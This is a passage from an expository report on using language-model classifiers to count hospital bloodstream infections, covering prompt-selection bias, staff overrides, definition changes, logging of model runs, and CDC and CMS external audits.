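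People who want a particular result can usually get it by trying different models and prompts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. By choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings, they could produce a statistically significant effect where none existed 94.4% of the time, and hide a real effect 98.1% of the time. The manipulated analyses looked almost exactly like honest ones. Even with no intent to deceive, using the best models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of hypotheses, and the risk was highest for results near the significance threshold. Prompt wording explained very little of this accidental error, so for most hospitals, choosing among prompts to get a preferred result is probably a greater risk than using an ordinary prompt.

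Baumann and colleagues studied statistical tests rather than infection counts, but a hospital near the payment threshold faces a similar problem, because a small difference between prompts can decide whether it pays the penalty.

There appears to be no documented case of a hospital tilting an AI infection classifier, on purpose or by accident. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools are new and a tilt would be hard to see from outside. The nearest parallel is in billing. *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026) reports an analysis by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents health insurers. The analysis found that hospitals classified more inpatient stays as medically complex as they adopted AI for coding. An executive at the association said some of this might be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely. Insurers pay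 these bills, so they have an interest in that conclusion. As with infections, the totals alone can't show whether the software found conditions that people had overlooked or applied the definition too loosely.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest protection is to fix the settings before anyone sees how they affect the hospital's rate. Before testing against the outside reviewers' answer key, the hospital writes down the model and its version, the full prompt, the list of documents, the cut-off, the treatment of missing data, the review rule, and how it will choose between versions that pass. The people comparing versions need to see individual errors, but they don't need to know the current SIR or how many infections each version would report this quarter.

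If Barnes-Jewish had picked the version whose total came closest to the answer key, it would have chosen the one that flagged 283 infections, because that version's 47 misses and 39 false alarms nearly cancel out. Reviewing only the flagged cases would then remove the false alarms but leave the misses, for a count of 244. A hospital that plans to have people check every flagged case should decide how many charts they can read and keep the version that misses the fewest infections within that limit.

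Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the settings in advance and reporting every combination tried. Basnet and colleagues refined their prompts over several rounds but published the sensitivity and specificity of only the final version. This is common practice, but it means readers can't see how the count changed between rounds. Keeping all the results takes almost no effort, but committing to settings in advance means the hospital may have to keep using them for a while after noticing a flaw. Changes made after the tool goes into use need separate rules.

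Holding back cases for a final test is harder, because real infections are scarce. A hospital with 35 clear CLABSIs that uses 18 to write the prompt has 17 left for the test. A tool that detects all 17 could still have a true sensitivity of only about 80%.

Reviewing charts that the tool cleared is the only safeguard that finds missed infections in daily use. Reviewers should not know that the tool cleared a chart, so they will work at the slower, unassisted speed, taking about 15 hours for 37 charts or 40 hours for 95. Some of the charts should come from groups where misses are likely. In Mull and colleagues' 2020 study, all six missed infections were in patients whose notes mentioned an infection before the operation, because the model treated that as evidence against a new one. For CLABSI, the obvious group is cases that the tool attributed to another source. Other charts should still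 be chosen at random, because misses can occur where nobody has thought to look, as with the veterans treated outside VA hospitals.

The hospital should also decide what staff will do if the sample turns up a miss. A good rule is that they read every chart the tool cleared for the same reason, back to the last check that found no misses. Adding only the one case to the report would leave any others uncounted. Reading the extra charts can turn 15 hours of work into 100, so the hospital should agree on the rule before anyone knows the sample's result.

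Finally, the people who configure the tool should not be people the hospital rewards for low infection rates. Choosing between two defensible prompts is a judgement call, and someone whose bonus or appraisal depends on the rate will find the lower-counting one a little easier to defend, though no study seems to have tested this for infection surveillance. This rule could exclude infection preventionists, who know the NHSN definitions best but often work for the managers accountable for the rate. An IT analyst might be more neutral but write a worse prompt.

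Hospitals can divide the work by having preventionists write the prompts and explain the errors, while someone in compliance or internal audit holds the test cases, applies the selection rule and controls the live settings. A small hospital with one preventionist may have nobody for the second role and would have to borrow a colleague from another hospital. Even in a large hospital, everyone involved works for an organisation that loses money when the count rises.

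## Controlling overrides and drift once the tool is in use

Even if the tool's settings are fixed in advance, staff can still reverse any of its classifications. Hospitals were arguing about such reversals long before they had AI. The definitions, the staff and the software also change from year to year.

### Doctors who vetoed infections

In many hospitals, a preventionist would find that a case met the NHSN definition, and a senior doctor or a panel would then decide that it wasn't really an infection. *Public Reporting of Health Care–Associated Surveillance Data* (Talbot, Bratzler and colleagues, 2013) gives typical examples. In one, a patient who has had a central line for six days develops a fever, and *Staphylococcus epidermidis* grows from two separate blood specimens. Nobody finds another source, so the case counts as a CLABSI. A doctor then calls the result contamination, and the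 hospital leaves the case out of its report, even if the patient received antibiotics for it.

The paper contains the recommendations of the Healthcare Infection Control Practices Advisory Committee (HICPAC), a federal committee that advised CDC. The committee objected to vetoes partly because the people making them often had no training in surveillance and answered a different question, whether they would diagnose an infection. They also had a conflict of interest. Minutes of an earlier meeting, HICPAC (2012), describe panels that often included leaders accountable for the hospital's infection rate. If each hospital's doctors decide in their own way what counts as an infection, nobody can compare the hospitals' infection rates.

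*Diagnosing and Reporting of Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infections* (Beekmann, Diekema and colleagues, 2012) shows how far doctors' judgement can depart from the rules. The study surveyed infectious disease doctors about a patient with a central line, diarrhoea and bacteria in the blood. The case met the definition of a primary bloodstream infection whichever of three organisms the laboratory had found. But 83% of the doctors called it primary when the organism was a resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, 45% when it was a resistant enterococcus, and 36% when it was *Klebsiella*. The last two often live in the gut, so the doctors' reasoning was medically sensible. Even so, 37% would have taken the *Klebsiella* case out of the count by calling it secondary, and another 27% were not sure.

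HICPAC cited the same survey as evidence that 70% of infection prevention programmes used clinical judgement in this way. That figure includes hospitals that settled hard cases by consensus, which may have meant trained staff checking the criteria together. Only 13% of the doctors said a clinician could veto a case outright.

The committee's 2013 recommendations were:

1. Hospitals should use the NHSN definitions, and accept that these will sometimes disagree with a doctor's diagnosis.
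2. Hospital leaders should give the final decision to people trained in infection surveillance.
3. Leaders should let those people apply the definitions strictly, whatever the financial consequences.
4. Staff should record which criteria each event met, or why they excluded it.
5. Infection prevention staff may discuss difficult cases, but no panel or clinician should veto an event that meets the definition.
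6. Independent auditors should check the reports, look for a low CLABSI rate alongside rising numbers of secondary infections, and investigate claims that managers pressed staff to underreport.

Hospital training now covers the ban on superiors overruling preventionists. CHA's *Basic Training Webinar* (2021) lists failing to apply the definitions consistently as a breach of NHSN's rules of behaviour, and tells staff who dislike a definition to take it up with NHSN. Hospitals that allow the overruling described in the joint reminder from CDC and CMS can lose their NHSN enrolment.

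### The case for letting doctors object

Doctors stop trusting the infection prevention team when strict counting contradicts the clinical evidence often enough. *HICPAC lays down the letter of the law*, a hospital epidemiologist's blog post from the week the recommendations came out, describes a patient who arrived with pneumonia and got worse, which the hospital had to record as a possible ventilator-associated pneumonia. The writer also had to tell committees that a leukaemia patient's bloodstream infection officially counted as a CLABSI, although all the evidence suggested that the line was not the source. According to the post, some hospitals kept "two sets of books", one for the public and one that they believed.

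More recent evidence supports the complaint. *Recognizing asymptomatic bacteriuria in the surveillance of catheter-associated urinary tract infections* reports that chart review found many of the urinary infections one hospital counted under NHSN rules were bacteria in the urine without an infection. In 70% of those cases, the patient's fever had another source.

But a veto is a poor remedy because it can only remove cases. The Dartmouth doctors rejected 13 of the 63 CLABSIs counted under the NHSN rules but added 20 that the rules had missed. A panel that reviewed only the cases meeting the definition would have removed the 13 and never seen the 20, so the hospital would have reported 50. That is further from the doctors' own count of 70 than the original 63.

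The blog post proposed faster changes to the definitions, or a central panel to settle disputes. CDC has since acted on one of the post's complaints. Many infections with gut organisms in patients with very few white blood cells no longer count towards any hospital's CLABSI score. A hospital can properly keep a separate count based on its doctors' opinions if it labels that count as opinion and reports the one made under CDC's definitions.

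### Seventeen removed, three added

With AI, the preventionist's decision can become an override of the tool. Some overrides are necessary, since CDC requires the preventionist to make the final determination and the tool will make mistakes. A good override identifies the criterion the tool got wrong. For example, staff may have removed the line three days earlier. An override based only on "The team doesn't think this is a line infection" gives the team the same veto it had before the tool.

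Suppose a hospital's staff override the tool 20 times in a year. Seventeen of the overrides remove an infection from the count and three add one. If each override were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would be rare. There are 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 ways to choose none, one, two or three of the 20 overrides as additions, out of 2²⁰ possible patterns. Doubling the result, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives the two-sided sign test:

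p = 2 × 1,351 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.003

That looks damning, but there is no reason to expect an even split. Most of the published tests found that language models call too many infections, and a careful reviewer will therefore remove more than they add. Here are two invented hospitals, each with 200 candidate events, 40 real CLABSIs and the same 17–3 split:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
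| Infections the tool called | 54 | 40 |
| False alarms among them | 17 | 10 |
| Real infections the tool missed | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms staff removed | 17 | 10 |
| Real infections staff removed | 0 | 7 |
| Missed infections staff added | 3 | 3 |
| Infections reported | 40 | 26 |

Hospital A's staff corrected every mistake and reported the right number. Hospital B's staff removed seven real infections from the count and did not add seven that the tool had missed. If CDC had predicted 40 infections for each hospital, A would have an SIR of 1.00 and B an SIR of 0.65, but the sign test would give both the same p-value.

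An even split between overrides that add infections and overrides that remove them doesn't prove much either. If a tool misses far more infections than it falsely reports, honest overrides should mostly add cases, and equal numbers would be suspicious. If staff open only the charts the tool flags, every override will remove an infection, because staff never see the infections the tool missed.

Someone has to reread the charts to tell Hospital A from Hospital B. An outside preventionist should review all 20 overridden cases, mixed with cases where staff accepted the tool's answer, without knowing what the tool or the staff decided. The accepted cases are essential because Hospital B's seven uncorrected misses are not among its overrides, so a review of overrides alone would find only half of the problem.

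The useful comparison is between the share of false alarms that staff corrected and the share of missed infections that they corrected. At Hospital B, staff corrected all 10 false alarms but only 3 of 10 missed infections, so the infection count is too low. This could happen without dishonesty, because staff look harder at a case that will count against the hospital. Rereading 20 overrides would take about eight hours at the 25 minutes per chart that Morgan and colleagues measured for unassisted review. Finding the uncorrected misses takes longer, because it requires reviewing a sample of the charts that the tool cleared.

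### When CDC changes the rules

A count can also drift when nobody overrides it. The largest documented shifts came from changes to CDC's definitions. In 2015, CDC stopped counting urinary infections if the culture grew only yeast or other non-bacterial organisms, or if it had fewer than 100,000 bacterial colonies per millilitre. According to CDC's *2015 SIRs Using Historical Baselines*, the national SIR for urinary infections from catheters fell 43% in a year, from 1.000 to 0.569. When CDC also removed the non-bacterial cases from the 2014 figures, the drop was 17.1%, and part of that came from the new colony threshold.

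The national CLABSI ratio rose instead, from 0.495 to 0.603 (21.8%). Had it stayed at 0.495, hospitals would have reported about 4,900 fewer CLABSIs in 2015. One reason was that reviewers could no longer attribute yeast in the blood to a yeast infection of the urine. This probably explains little of the rise, since yeasts' share of the organisms in CLABSIs grew only from 15.0% in 2014 to 16.6% in 2015. CDC also set fixed time limits for meeting the criteria, which left fewer chances to misclassify a bloodstream infection as secondary. If that accounts for much of the remaining increase, reviewers' discretion in classifying infections as secondary had been keeping thousands of cases a year out of the national count.

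A hospital that started using a classifier in January 2015 could easily have credited it with the fall in urinary infections and blamed it for the rise in CLABSIs.

The changes for 2026 are smaller, but several affect the CLABSI count. CDC (2026) now lets hospitals attribute matching bacteria in the blood to a bone infection for the rest of the patient's stay. Suppose a patient has a bone infection with *Staphylococcus aureus* on 1 March, and the same organism appears in his blood on 10 April, while he is still in hospital and has an eligible line. The old rules would have counted this as a CLABSI, but the new ones treat it as secondary to the bone infection. Patients with artificial hearts have a new exclusion, and several kinds of *E. coli* that cause diarrhoea no longer count as CLABSI organisms.

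A hospital needs to update the tool's data as well as its prompt. The classification of some surgical infections now depends on whether a doctor gave antibiotics for at least two days after the wound was opened. A tool can't apply that rule without prescription records, however good its prompt is. The urinary-infection tool in *The best of both worlds* follows the January 2025 definition and would probably need little work for 2026, because CDC mostly reworded and rearranged the urinary chapter.

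The new baseline changes the predicted number of infections, which is the SIR's denominator. CDC's *HAI Rebaseline FAQs* (2023) explain that CDC predicts each hospital's infections with a regression model built on one year's national data. CDC has now replaced the 2015 data with data from 2022. A hospital with 8 CLABSIs might have an SIR of 0.80 if the old model predicts 10 infections and 1.00 if the new one predicts 8, even though no infection has been classified differently. APIC GL's *NHSN Rebaseline*, a presentation for infection preventionists, gives fall 2026 as the date of the first public reporting of the new ratios on CMS's comparison website. Hospitals can easily separate the effect of the new baseline from changes in classification, because CDC's *Which Baseline Should I Use for My SIR Analyses* (2024) allows them to calculate the SIR with either baseline for any year from 2022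 onwards.

CDC's changes apply to every hospital at once. If they raised or lowered all SIRs by the same proportion, no hospital would move in CMS's ranking. In practice they favour some hospitals over others, such as those with many bone infections. But a change in one hospital's staff or software changes only that hospital's SIR, so it can affect the hospital's payment more directly.

### When the staff or the software changes

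The way people interpret a rule can change without anyone announcing it. This can happen when a new preventionist arrives, a training course emphasises a different example, or an exhausted team stops arguing with the intensive care unit. *Surveillance under pressure* (2013) describes pressure for zero CLABSIs passing from administrators to unit directors and then to the infection prevention team. It compares a preventionist who reclassifies a CLABSI after a director's call with a police officer who records a burglary as a theft after a commander's call. For the patient with *Pseudomonas* in his blood, the only change might be that the team starts to accept "little change" on a chest X-ray report as proof of a persistent infiltrate.

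The tool changes when a vendor replaces the model, when someone edits the prompt, or when the hospital reorganises the notes the tool reads. In Alzyood and colleagues' test, rewording the prompt alone cut the count by about a quarter. But a change may also leave the number of flagged cases almost the same, as happened when the Department of Veterans Affairs revised its heart-device tool.

The best way to tell these causes apart is to keep a fixed set of charts, labelled by an outside panel, and classify it again after every change. The hospital changes one thing at a time. Here are invented results for 200 charts:

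| Who or what classifies the 200 charts | Rules | CLABSIs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside panel | 2025 | 40 |
| Outside panel | 2026 | 38 |
| Old model, old prompt | 2025 | 41 |
| Old model, updated prompt | 2026 | 39 |
| New model, updated prompt | 2026 | 34 |
| Hospital's preventionists in 2025, without the tool | 2025 | 40 |
| Hospital's preventionists in 2026, without the tool | 2026 | 35 |

The new definitions remove two infections, and the updated prompt lowers the tool's count by the same number. The new model then removes another five without justification. The preventionists' count falls by five, two because of the definitions and three because their own reading changed. A hospital that made all these changes in January would see the tool's count fall from 41 to 34 and would not know why.

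*Dropping the urine culture*, a study of a programme to reduce unnecessary urine tests, used the same principle. It reclassified its 2014 infections under the 2015 definition, so that a change caused by the new definition would not be mistaken for an effect of the programme.

The hospital should compare the two versions case by case, because gains and losses can cancel out in the totals. If the new model drops six infections and adds one, the panel's labels will show which of the seven changes were mistakes. The hospital should also run each version several times before comparing it with another. If the old model called 39, 35 and 42 infections on three runs, a count of 34 from the new model would be much weaker evidence of a change than if the old model had called 39 every time.

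Prompt writers who can see a fixed set will gradually fit the tool to it, and preventionists may remember charts they have read before. The set also can't show whether the hospital's current records have changed. If doctors start using a note template that mentions pneumonia more often, the tool will give the same answers on the old charts while its count for current patients falls. The hospital therefore needs some newly labelled charts each year. It should also run the fixed set every month, in case the vendor has changed the tool without saying so.

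Once the tool is live, the hospital should approve changes based on errors in both directions on the fixed set, before anyone sees how the new version changes the current SIR. If a flaw is too urgent to wait for this, the hospital can have people review the affected cases while it tests a fix. It should then rerun every chart the flaw could have affected, including those where the correction adds an infection. CMS accepts corrections until four and a half months after the quarter ends, so a hospital that finds a fault in May can still correct its January cases. The tool must apply the rules in force on the date of each infection, so in January it will still need the previous year's prompt for December's cases.

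### What the log should contain

None of these checks is possible unless the hospital knows what the tool did. For each candidate event, the software should save a record that staff can't edit. This is how it might look for the man with *Pseudomonas*:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and settings, in use since 1 April |
| Prompt | Full text of version 14, using the 2026 definitions |
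| Inputs seen | Blood culture, 11 notes, X-ray report of 9 June; report of 12 June failed to load |
| Output | CLABSI; no persistent infiltrate found |
| Runs | Two; the first timed out |
| Override | Changed to secondary to pneumonia on 16 June |
| Reason | "Little change" on 12 June read as a persistent infiltrate |
| Person | Infection preventionist, after a call from the unit's director |

The entry shows that the tool ran without the second X-ray report, so its answer deserves little weight. It also shows that the override depends on one debatable reading of two words. Because the recorded reason is more specific than "clinical judgement", an outsider can check it by rerunning the tool with the missing report and asking about the telephone call.

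The main argument for preferring a logged model to a committee is that an auditor can rerun the model's decisions. With a saved model and prompt, the auditor can repeat a classification a hundred times, or change only the unit's name and see whether the answer changes. A committee's minutes may record its verdict and perhaps a reason, but nobody can ask the same people to decide again with no memory of the case. The auditor shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation, though, because Alzyood and colleagues found that a model can describe the deciding fact correctly and still give the wrong answer.

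The argument fails if the log is incomplete. Suppose a tool calls a certain kind of doubtful case a CLABSI on 70% of runs. If staff run it once on each of 20 such cases, the hospital will report 14 on average. If they can run it up to three times and keep the first answer that clears the case, the chance that a case stays in the count falls to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, and the hospital will report about 7, even though nobody has overridden the tool. A log that keeps only the last run would show no sign of this, and it would be more misleading than a committee with no records, because people would trust it.

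Failed runs matter for a similar reason. Patients who spend months in hospital often have lines for a long time, and their charts are the longest and so probably the most likely to exceed a model's limits. The software should automatically number every run, including failures and refusals. Someone should then compare the log with the laboratory's own list of positive blood cultures to find cases with no entry. This won't catch a person who pastes the chart into a different chatbot before deciding how to word an override.

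### Whether people still check the answers

A complete log can show that a preventionist accepted the tool's proposed classification, but not whether they read the chart. They can leave the proposal unchanged as easily as the prefilled billing entries that Bastani and colleagues were told about.

The studies of AI-assisted infection review contain only indirect evidence on whether experts simply approve the AI's answers. In Morgan and colleagues' test, the AI alone was wrong on 22 of 220 cases and experts using it were wrong on 15. If the experts saw the same answers, they must have rejected at least seven of them, so they were not approving everything. But the totals don't show how many of the experts' 15 errors were AI mistakes they had accepted. AlShanqeeti and colleagues' experts disagreed with the model about the source of infection in 17 of 52 cases, so they weren't accepting its answers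 blindly either. But because they had already seen those answers, nobody can tell how many of the 35 agreements they would have reached independently.

A hospital can use its labelled charts to measure how much staff defer to the tool. It picks, say, 20 real infections that the tool wrongly cleared. Some preventionists classify them before seeing the tool's answer and others afterwards. If the first group finds 16 of the 20 on average and the second finds 10, seeing the answer made staff miss six more infections. The hospital should repeat the test with 20 false alarms, because staff who keep rejecting false alarms but stop noticing missed infections will lower the reported infection count, even if they miss those infections only by agreeing with the tool.

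The log can make this worse if staff must write a reason for an override but can accept an answer with one click, because agreeing is then always less work. Following HICPAC's fourth recommendation avoids this problem, because staff would give the criteria behind every decision. Writing one line for each accepted answer might take a minute, or about eight hours a year for 500 charts. Reviewers most often dispute whether the bacteria came from another source, so the preventionist could record an answer to that question before the software shows its own. This would give up some of the time the tool saves, but the hospital would have an independent human judgment on every case most likely to affect its score.

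## Auditing the reports from outside

Everyone who configures, checks or overrides a hospital's tool works for the hospital, so a mistake that lowers the infection count can go uncorrected despite every internal check. External validation, in which outsiders reread a sample of the charts, can catch it. State health departments run these audits with guidance from CDC. CMS runs a separate national check, which can cost a hospital money.

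### How an audit works

CDC's *2025 NHSN Patient Safety External Validation Toolkit* (2026) describes a procedure that takes a state about 26 weeks. The agency's *2025 NHSN CLABSI External Validation Toolkit* (2026) adds the sampling rules for CLABSIs.

1. Choose the hospitals. One method looks for hospitals with many predicted infections and few or no reported ones. Another draws hospitals at random, which gives a fairer picture of the whole state.
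2. Freeze the data. The auditors download the hospital's reports before they pick any charts, so that later edits can't affect the comparison.
3. Get the list of positive blood cultures. CDC generally wants it to come straight from the laboratory's own computer system and not from a vendor's data-mining software, which may leave some out. If an infection the hospital reported is missing from the list, the auditors know that the list may be incomplete.
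4. Draw the sample, usually 40 charts. Twenty are CLABSIs the hospital reported, and 20 are positive cultures it didn't report. If it reported fewer than 20, the auditors add more of the unreported ones.
5. Read the charts blind. The auditors shuffle the sample and classify each case, using a form that goes through the criteria, before they find out which ones the hospital reported.
6. Settle disagreements. Auditors and preventionists go back to the chart together to see what either side overlooked. Only documented facts count. If they still disagree, CDC decides.
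7. Correct the data. If the same mistake could have affected other charts, the hospital has to review those too.

When CDC samples unreported cases, it favours organisms that let it check particular skills. It includes yeast in the blood because a hospital may wrongly attribute it to yeast pneumonia, which the definition mostly rules out. It includes MRSA, a drug-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, because some hospitals assume that a patient who already carried it on admission can't later develop a reportable MRSA bloodstream infection. It uses gut bacteria to check whether staff can tell a primary infection from a secondary one.

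### What state audits have found

New York was early to audit hospitals' infection reports. According to *More on CLABSI validation* (2013), a blog post about the results, between 2007 and 2010 hospitals there reported 71% of the CLABSIs they should have. The yearly figure stayed between 68% and 74%, so four years of audits brought no visible improvement. In medical intensive care units, the figure for 2010 was only 46%. Specificity ranged from 90% to 99%.

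A hospital with those figures can still agree with the auditors on most charts. Suppose 100 charts include 20 real CLABSIs. At 71% sensitivity, the hospital misses about six. It also wrongly reports about one of the other 80 charts at 99% specificity, or eight at 90%. It therefore agrees with the auditors on about 86 to 93 charts, while leaving out more than a quarter of its infections.

More recent results can look much better. The Virginia Department of Health's *NHSN EVP CLABSI Statewide Summary Report 2023* (2024) gives audit results for eight of the state's 78 acute care hospitals. Auditors reviewed 320 cases, found 15 reportable CLABSIs, and agreed with the hospitals on every case. That is encouraging, but 15 infections are too few to establish much, since a true sensitivity of 78% could still produce a perfect result. Overall agreement is also weak evidence, because the hospitals would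 have agreed with the auditors on 305 of the 320 cases, or 95%, even if they had reported no infections.

CDC still describes underreporting as a concern, and it treats these audits largely as training. In its model invitation, it tells hospitals that the audit has nothing to do with regulatory inspections and promises to keep their identities confidential. In some states, hospitals can refuse access to the records. Bagchi and colleagues, whose 2018 review of state audits appears in IVTeam's *CLABSI underreporting and data accuracy remains a major concern*, value this collaborative approach because it builds relationships and teaches staff. It probably helps with honest mistakes, but a hospital that undercounts on purpose has less reason to accept the invitation.

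### The inspector general's review

CMS's national check carries a penalty. The HHS Office of Inspector General examined the check for payment year 2016, which covered data from mid-2013 to mid-2014. CMS checked 449 hospitals, 400 chosen at random and 49 targeted. It could review up to 48 infection cases per hospital but reviewed 11,097 in total, or about 25 per hospital.

Of the 449 hospitals, 443 passed. The six that failed lost 0.6% of their Medicare payments, which would be $1.2 million for a hospital that receives $200 million. CMS also excluded them from the Value-Based Purchasing Program for a year, although the inspector general pointed out that this could spare a hospital a penalty under that program.

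The more serious finding was that CMS staff had identified 96 hospitals with aberrant data patterns but targeted none of them for that reason. They gave priority to hospitals that had failed to report at least half of their infections in the previous check, which made up 25 of the 49 targeted. Another 14 had only narrowly passed. Giving those hospitals priority was sensible, but the rules allowed CMS to target 200 hospitals, so it could have included all 96 as well.

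Hospitals also supplied the lists of cultures from which CMS drew its sample. If a hospital left a positive culture off the list, CMS would never ask for that chart. CMS agreed with the inspector general's recommendation to look for suspicious patterns, such as an unusual share of infections present on admission, and send auditors to the hospitals that showed them.

Even a better-targeted check can't detect underculturing if it starts from culture results, because a patient whose blood nobody cultured is not on any list. A commenter raised this problem under *The Playing Field is Still Warped* (2017), an infection specialist's blog post about the review.

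### How CMS checks hospitals now

CMS has since moved the infection check into the Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program and changed most of the numbers. CMS's *Supporting Statement* gives the current rules.

| | Payment year 2016 | Current rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals chosen at random | 400 | Up to 200 |
| Hospitals targeted | 49, out of 200 allowed | Up to 200 |
| Infection charts per hospital | Up to 48 a year | Up to 40 a year |
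| What the score covers | Infections and other measures of care | Infections only |
| Pass mark | 75%, with a margin for sampling error | Upper confidence limit of 75% or more |
| Cost of failing | 0.6% payment cut | Worst possible score on the infections checked |

CMS's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2029 Inpatient Hospitals Selected Randomly for Validation* (2026) announces the newest random sample of hospitals, whose 2026 data will be checked.

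CMS checks CLABSIs less than the table suggests. Its *Supporting Statement—Part A* says that only about half of the 400 selected hospitals have to send lists for CLABSIs and catheter-related urinary infections, while the other half send lists for MRSA and *C. difficile*. About 3,050 hospitals are eligible, so if each were equally likely to be chosen, CMS would check a given hospital's CLABSIs about once every 15 years. The 40 charts also have to cover surgical infections, so an even split would leave 13 or 14 for CLABSIs.

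The new penalty can be larger than the old one. A hospital that fails on CLABSIs, urinary infections and surgical infections gets the worst score on three of its six measures, which makes it more likely to rank in the worst quarter and lose 1% of its payments. But a hospital that would have been in the worst quarter anyway loses nothing more under this programme by failing.

CMS now has more room for targeted checks, but it isn't clear that it uses them to look for gaming. Quality Reporting Center's *Overview of FY 2027 Inpatient Data Validation Efforts for Hospitals Selected Randomly* (2024), written by a CMS contractor, lists abnormal and rapidly changing data patterns among the reasons for targeting a hospital. The list in CMS's supporting statement omits both but includes any hospital that CMS hasn't randomly selected in the past three years. CMS randomly selects 200 hospitals a year,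 or at most 600 in that time, so at least four-fifths of all hospitals meet this criterion.

Hospitals still compile the culture lists, on forms called validation templates. The Quality Reporting Center presentation states that "Validation templates are not validated." The contractor looks for obvious errors, such as a culture date outside the patient's stay. A hospital that sends no list can get up to ten zero scores for the quarter, but if a hospital leaves one culture off its list, nothing in the list shows the omission.

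The hospital also sends CMS the charts as PDF files and can't add anything afterwards, so the contractor advises hospitals to have their own experts review each record first. This is fair to hospitals, which would otherwise fail because of a missing page, but it means the auditors see the version of the chart that the hospital prepared. CDC discourages state auditors from working from copied records because copies don't give them access to everything.

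### Reporting nothing and still passing

Suppose auditors review 48 charts, 12 of which contain a reportable infection, and the hospital reported none of those infections. If correct negatives count as matches, the hospital scores 36 ÷ 48, or 75%, because it was right about the other 36 charts.

CMS's descriptions of the score leave some doubt about whether cases that both the hospital and CMS call negative count as matches. According to the Quality Reporting Center, CMS compares outcomes case by case and may record a mismatch when its reviewer and the hospital reach different outcomes. By that description, shared negatives are matches. But the CMS supporting statement describes an agreement rate between the infections the hospital reported and those CMS's reviewer identified, which could mean that only infections count. If so, the hospital would score 0 out of 12 and fail.

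If correct negatives do count, a score of exactly 75% would have fallen inside the margin of error in 2016. The hospital would neither have passed nor failed, and CMS could have targeted it the following year. Under the current rule it would pass comfortably. CMS uses a confidence interval based on the normal distribution, and with a 95% interval the upper limit is:

0.75 + 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.87

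With today's maximum of 40 charts, a hospital needs only 24 matches to raise its upper confidence limit to 75%, or 25 if CMS uses a 90% interval. Either way, it could have 15 reportable infections in the sample, report none of them, and pass.

A hospital that misses at least half of its infections becomes eligible for targeting by CMS the following year. But CMS lists this separately from failing the check, which suggests that a hospital can miss half of its infections and still pass.

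The allowance for sampling error is there for a good reason. Forty charts are a small sample, and without the allowance an accurate hospital could fail through bad luck. The trouble comes from putting two kinds of error into one score. Here are three invented hospitals, each with 10 real CLABSIs among 40 charts:

| | Infections reported | Real ones missed | False ones reported | Agreement | Sensitivity |
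|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 14 | 0 | 4 | 90% | 100% |
| Hospital B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 90% | 60% |
| Hospital C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 75% | 0% |

A and B get the same score, although A overstated its infections by 40% and B understated them by 40%. Only B gains from its mistakes. CMS should therefore score missed infections separately and give them their own pass mark.

That would need more infections per hospital than CMS collects now. Hospital B's sensitivity of 60% comes from 10 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. CMS could combine several years of checks, or choose charts that are more likely to contain an infection.

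The way auditors draw the sample also affects how to calculate the share of infections a hospital reported. Under CDC's method, suppose a hospital correctly reported 20 CLABSIs and had another 200 positive cultures that it didn't report. The auditors read all 20 reported cases and 20 of the 200 others, and find two missed infections. They read only a tenth of the unreported cases, so if the rest were similar, the hospital missed about 20 infections and reported 20 out of 40, or 50%. Dividing 20 by the 22 infections the auditors found gives 91%, which is wrong because it ignores any infections in the 180 cases they didn't read. The 50% estimate is rough, because it depends on two cases and CDC deliberately picks certain organisms.

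### What automation changes

A classifier that treats "little change" on an X-ray report as proof of a persistent infiltrate may repeat the error in every chart with similar wording, whereas a tired preventionist may misread one chart and get the next one right. This consistency can help an auditor a great deal, because once someone finds the error, the hospital can search for the phrase and rerun every affected case. That is easier than reconstructing a preventionist's reasoning months later.

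But an auditor may miss the problem when checking a single hospital. If 3% of the unreported cases contain the troublesome wording, a random sample of 20 has a 54% chance of including none of them. Thirty hospitals with the same tool would contribute 600 charts, about 18 of which would have the wording. One missed infection at each of a dozen hospitals looks like ordinary human error unless auditors know that the hospitals all use the same software. Auditors should therefore record which tool, model and prompt each hospital used, and analyse the results by tool as well as by hospital.

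A shared tool also weakens any method of finding unusual hospitals. Imagine 100 identical hospitals, each with 10 real CLABSIs and 10 predicted, and a tool that misses two of every ten. If one hospital uses the tool, its SIR is 0.80 and the rest have 1.00, so it stands out, though in reality chance would blur the difference. If 80 hospitals use it, the average SIR is 0.84 and the 20 accurate hospitals are the unusual ones. CMS penalises the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals, so on this measure all 20 would be among the bottom 25.

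Comparing hospitals' reports with CDC's predictions would reveal the problem only for a while. The national SIR would fall at first as hospitals adopted the tool, though people might well mistake this for better prevention. When CDC next rebuilt its predictions from national data, it would predict 8.4 infections per hospital instead of 10. Hospitals with the tool would then have an SIR of 0.95, which looks normal, and hospitals that reported accurately would have an SIR of 1.19.

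Auditors may want to use AI too, since faster reading would allow larger samples. But if they use the same model as the hospital, they may repeat its mistakes. Suppose a hospital's tool catches 80 of 100 real infections, a sensitivity of 80%. Auditors who work independently find 18 of the 20 it missed and calculate its sensitivity as 80 out of 98, or 82%. Auditors who use the same model find only two of the 20 and calculate 80 out of 82, or 98%.

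Using a different vendor's product doesn't guarantee independence, because two products can use the same underlying model. Even different models may share a weakness, such as naming a source for an infection when the chart doesn't support one. It seems reasonable to let AI gather the relevant passages or suggest extra charts for review, as long as people classify some of the cases before they see any model's answer. Human auditors also share blind spots, as when the three North Carolina preventionists made the same mistake, but the audit shouldn't add the hospital's blind spots to theirs.

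Audits are also slow. CMS expected to finish checking 2024 data around January 2026. On the same schedule, the final result for a case from January 2026 would arrive around January 2028, by which time the hospital may have replaced its model several times. If neither the hospital nor the vendor has kept the old version, nobody will be able to rerun it.

### Better lists, samples and tests

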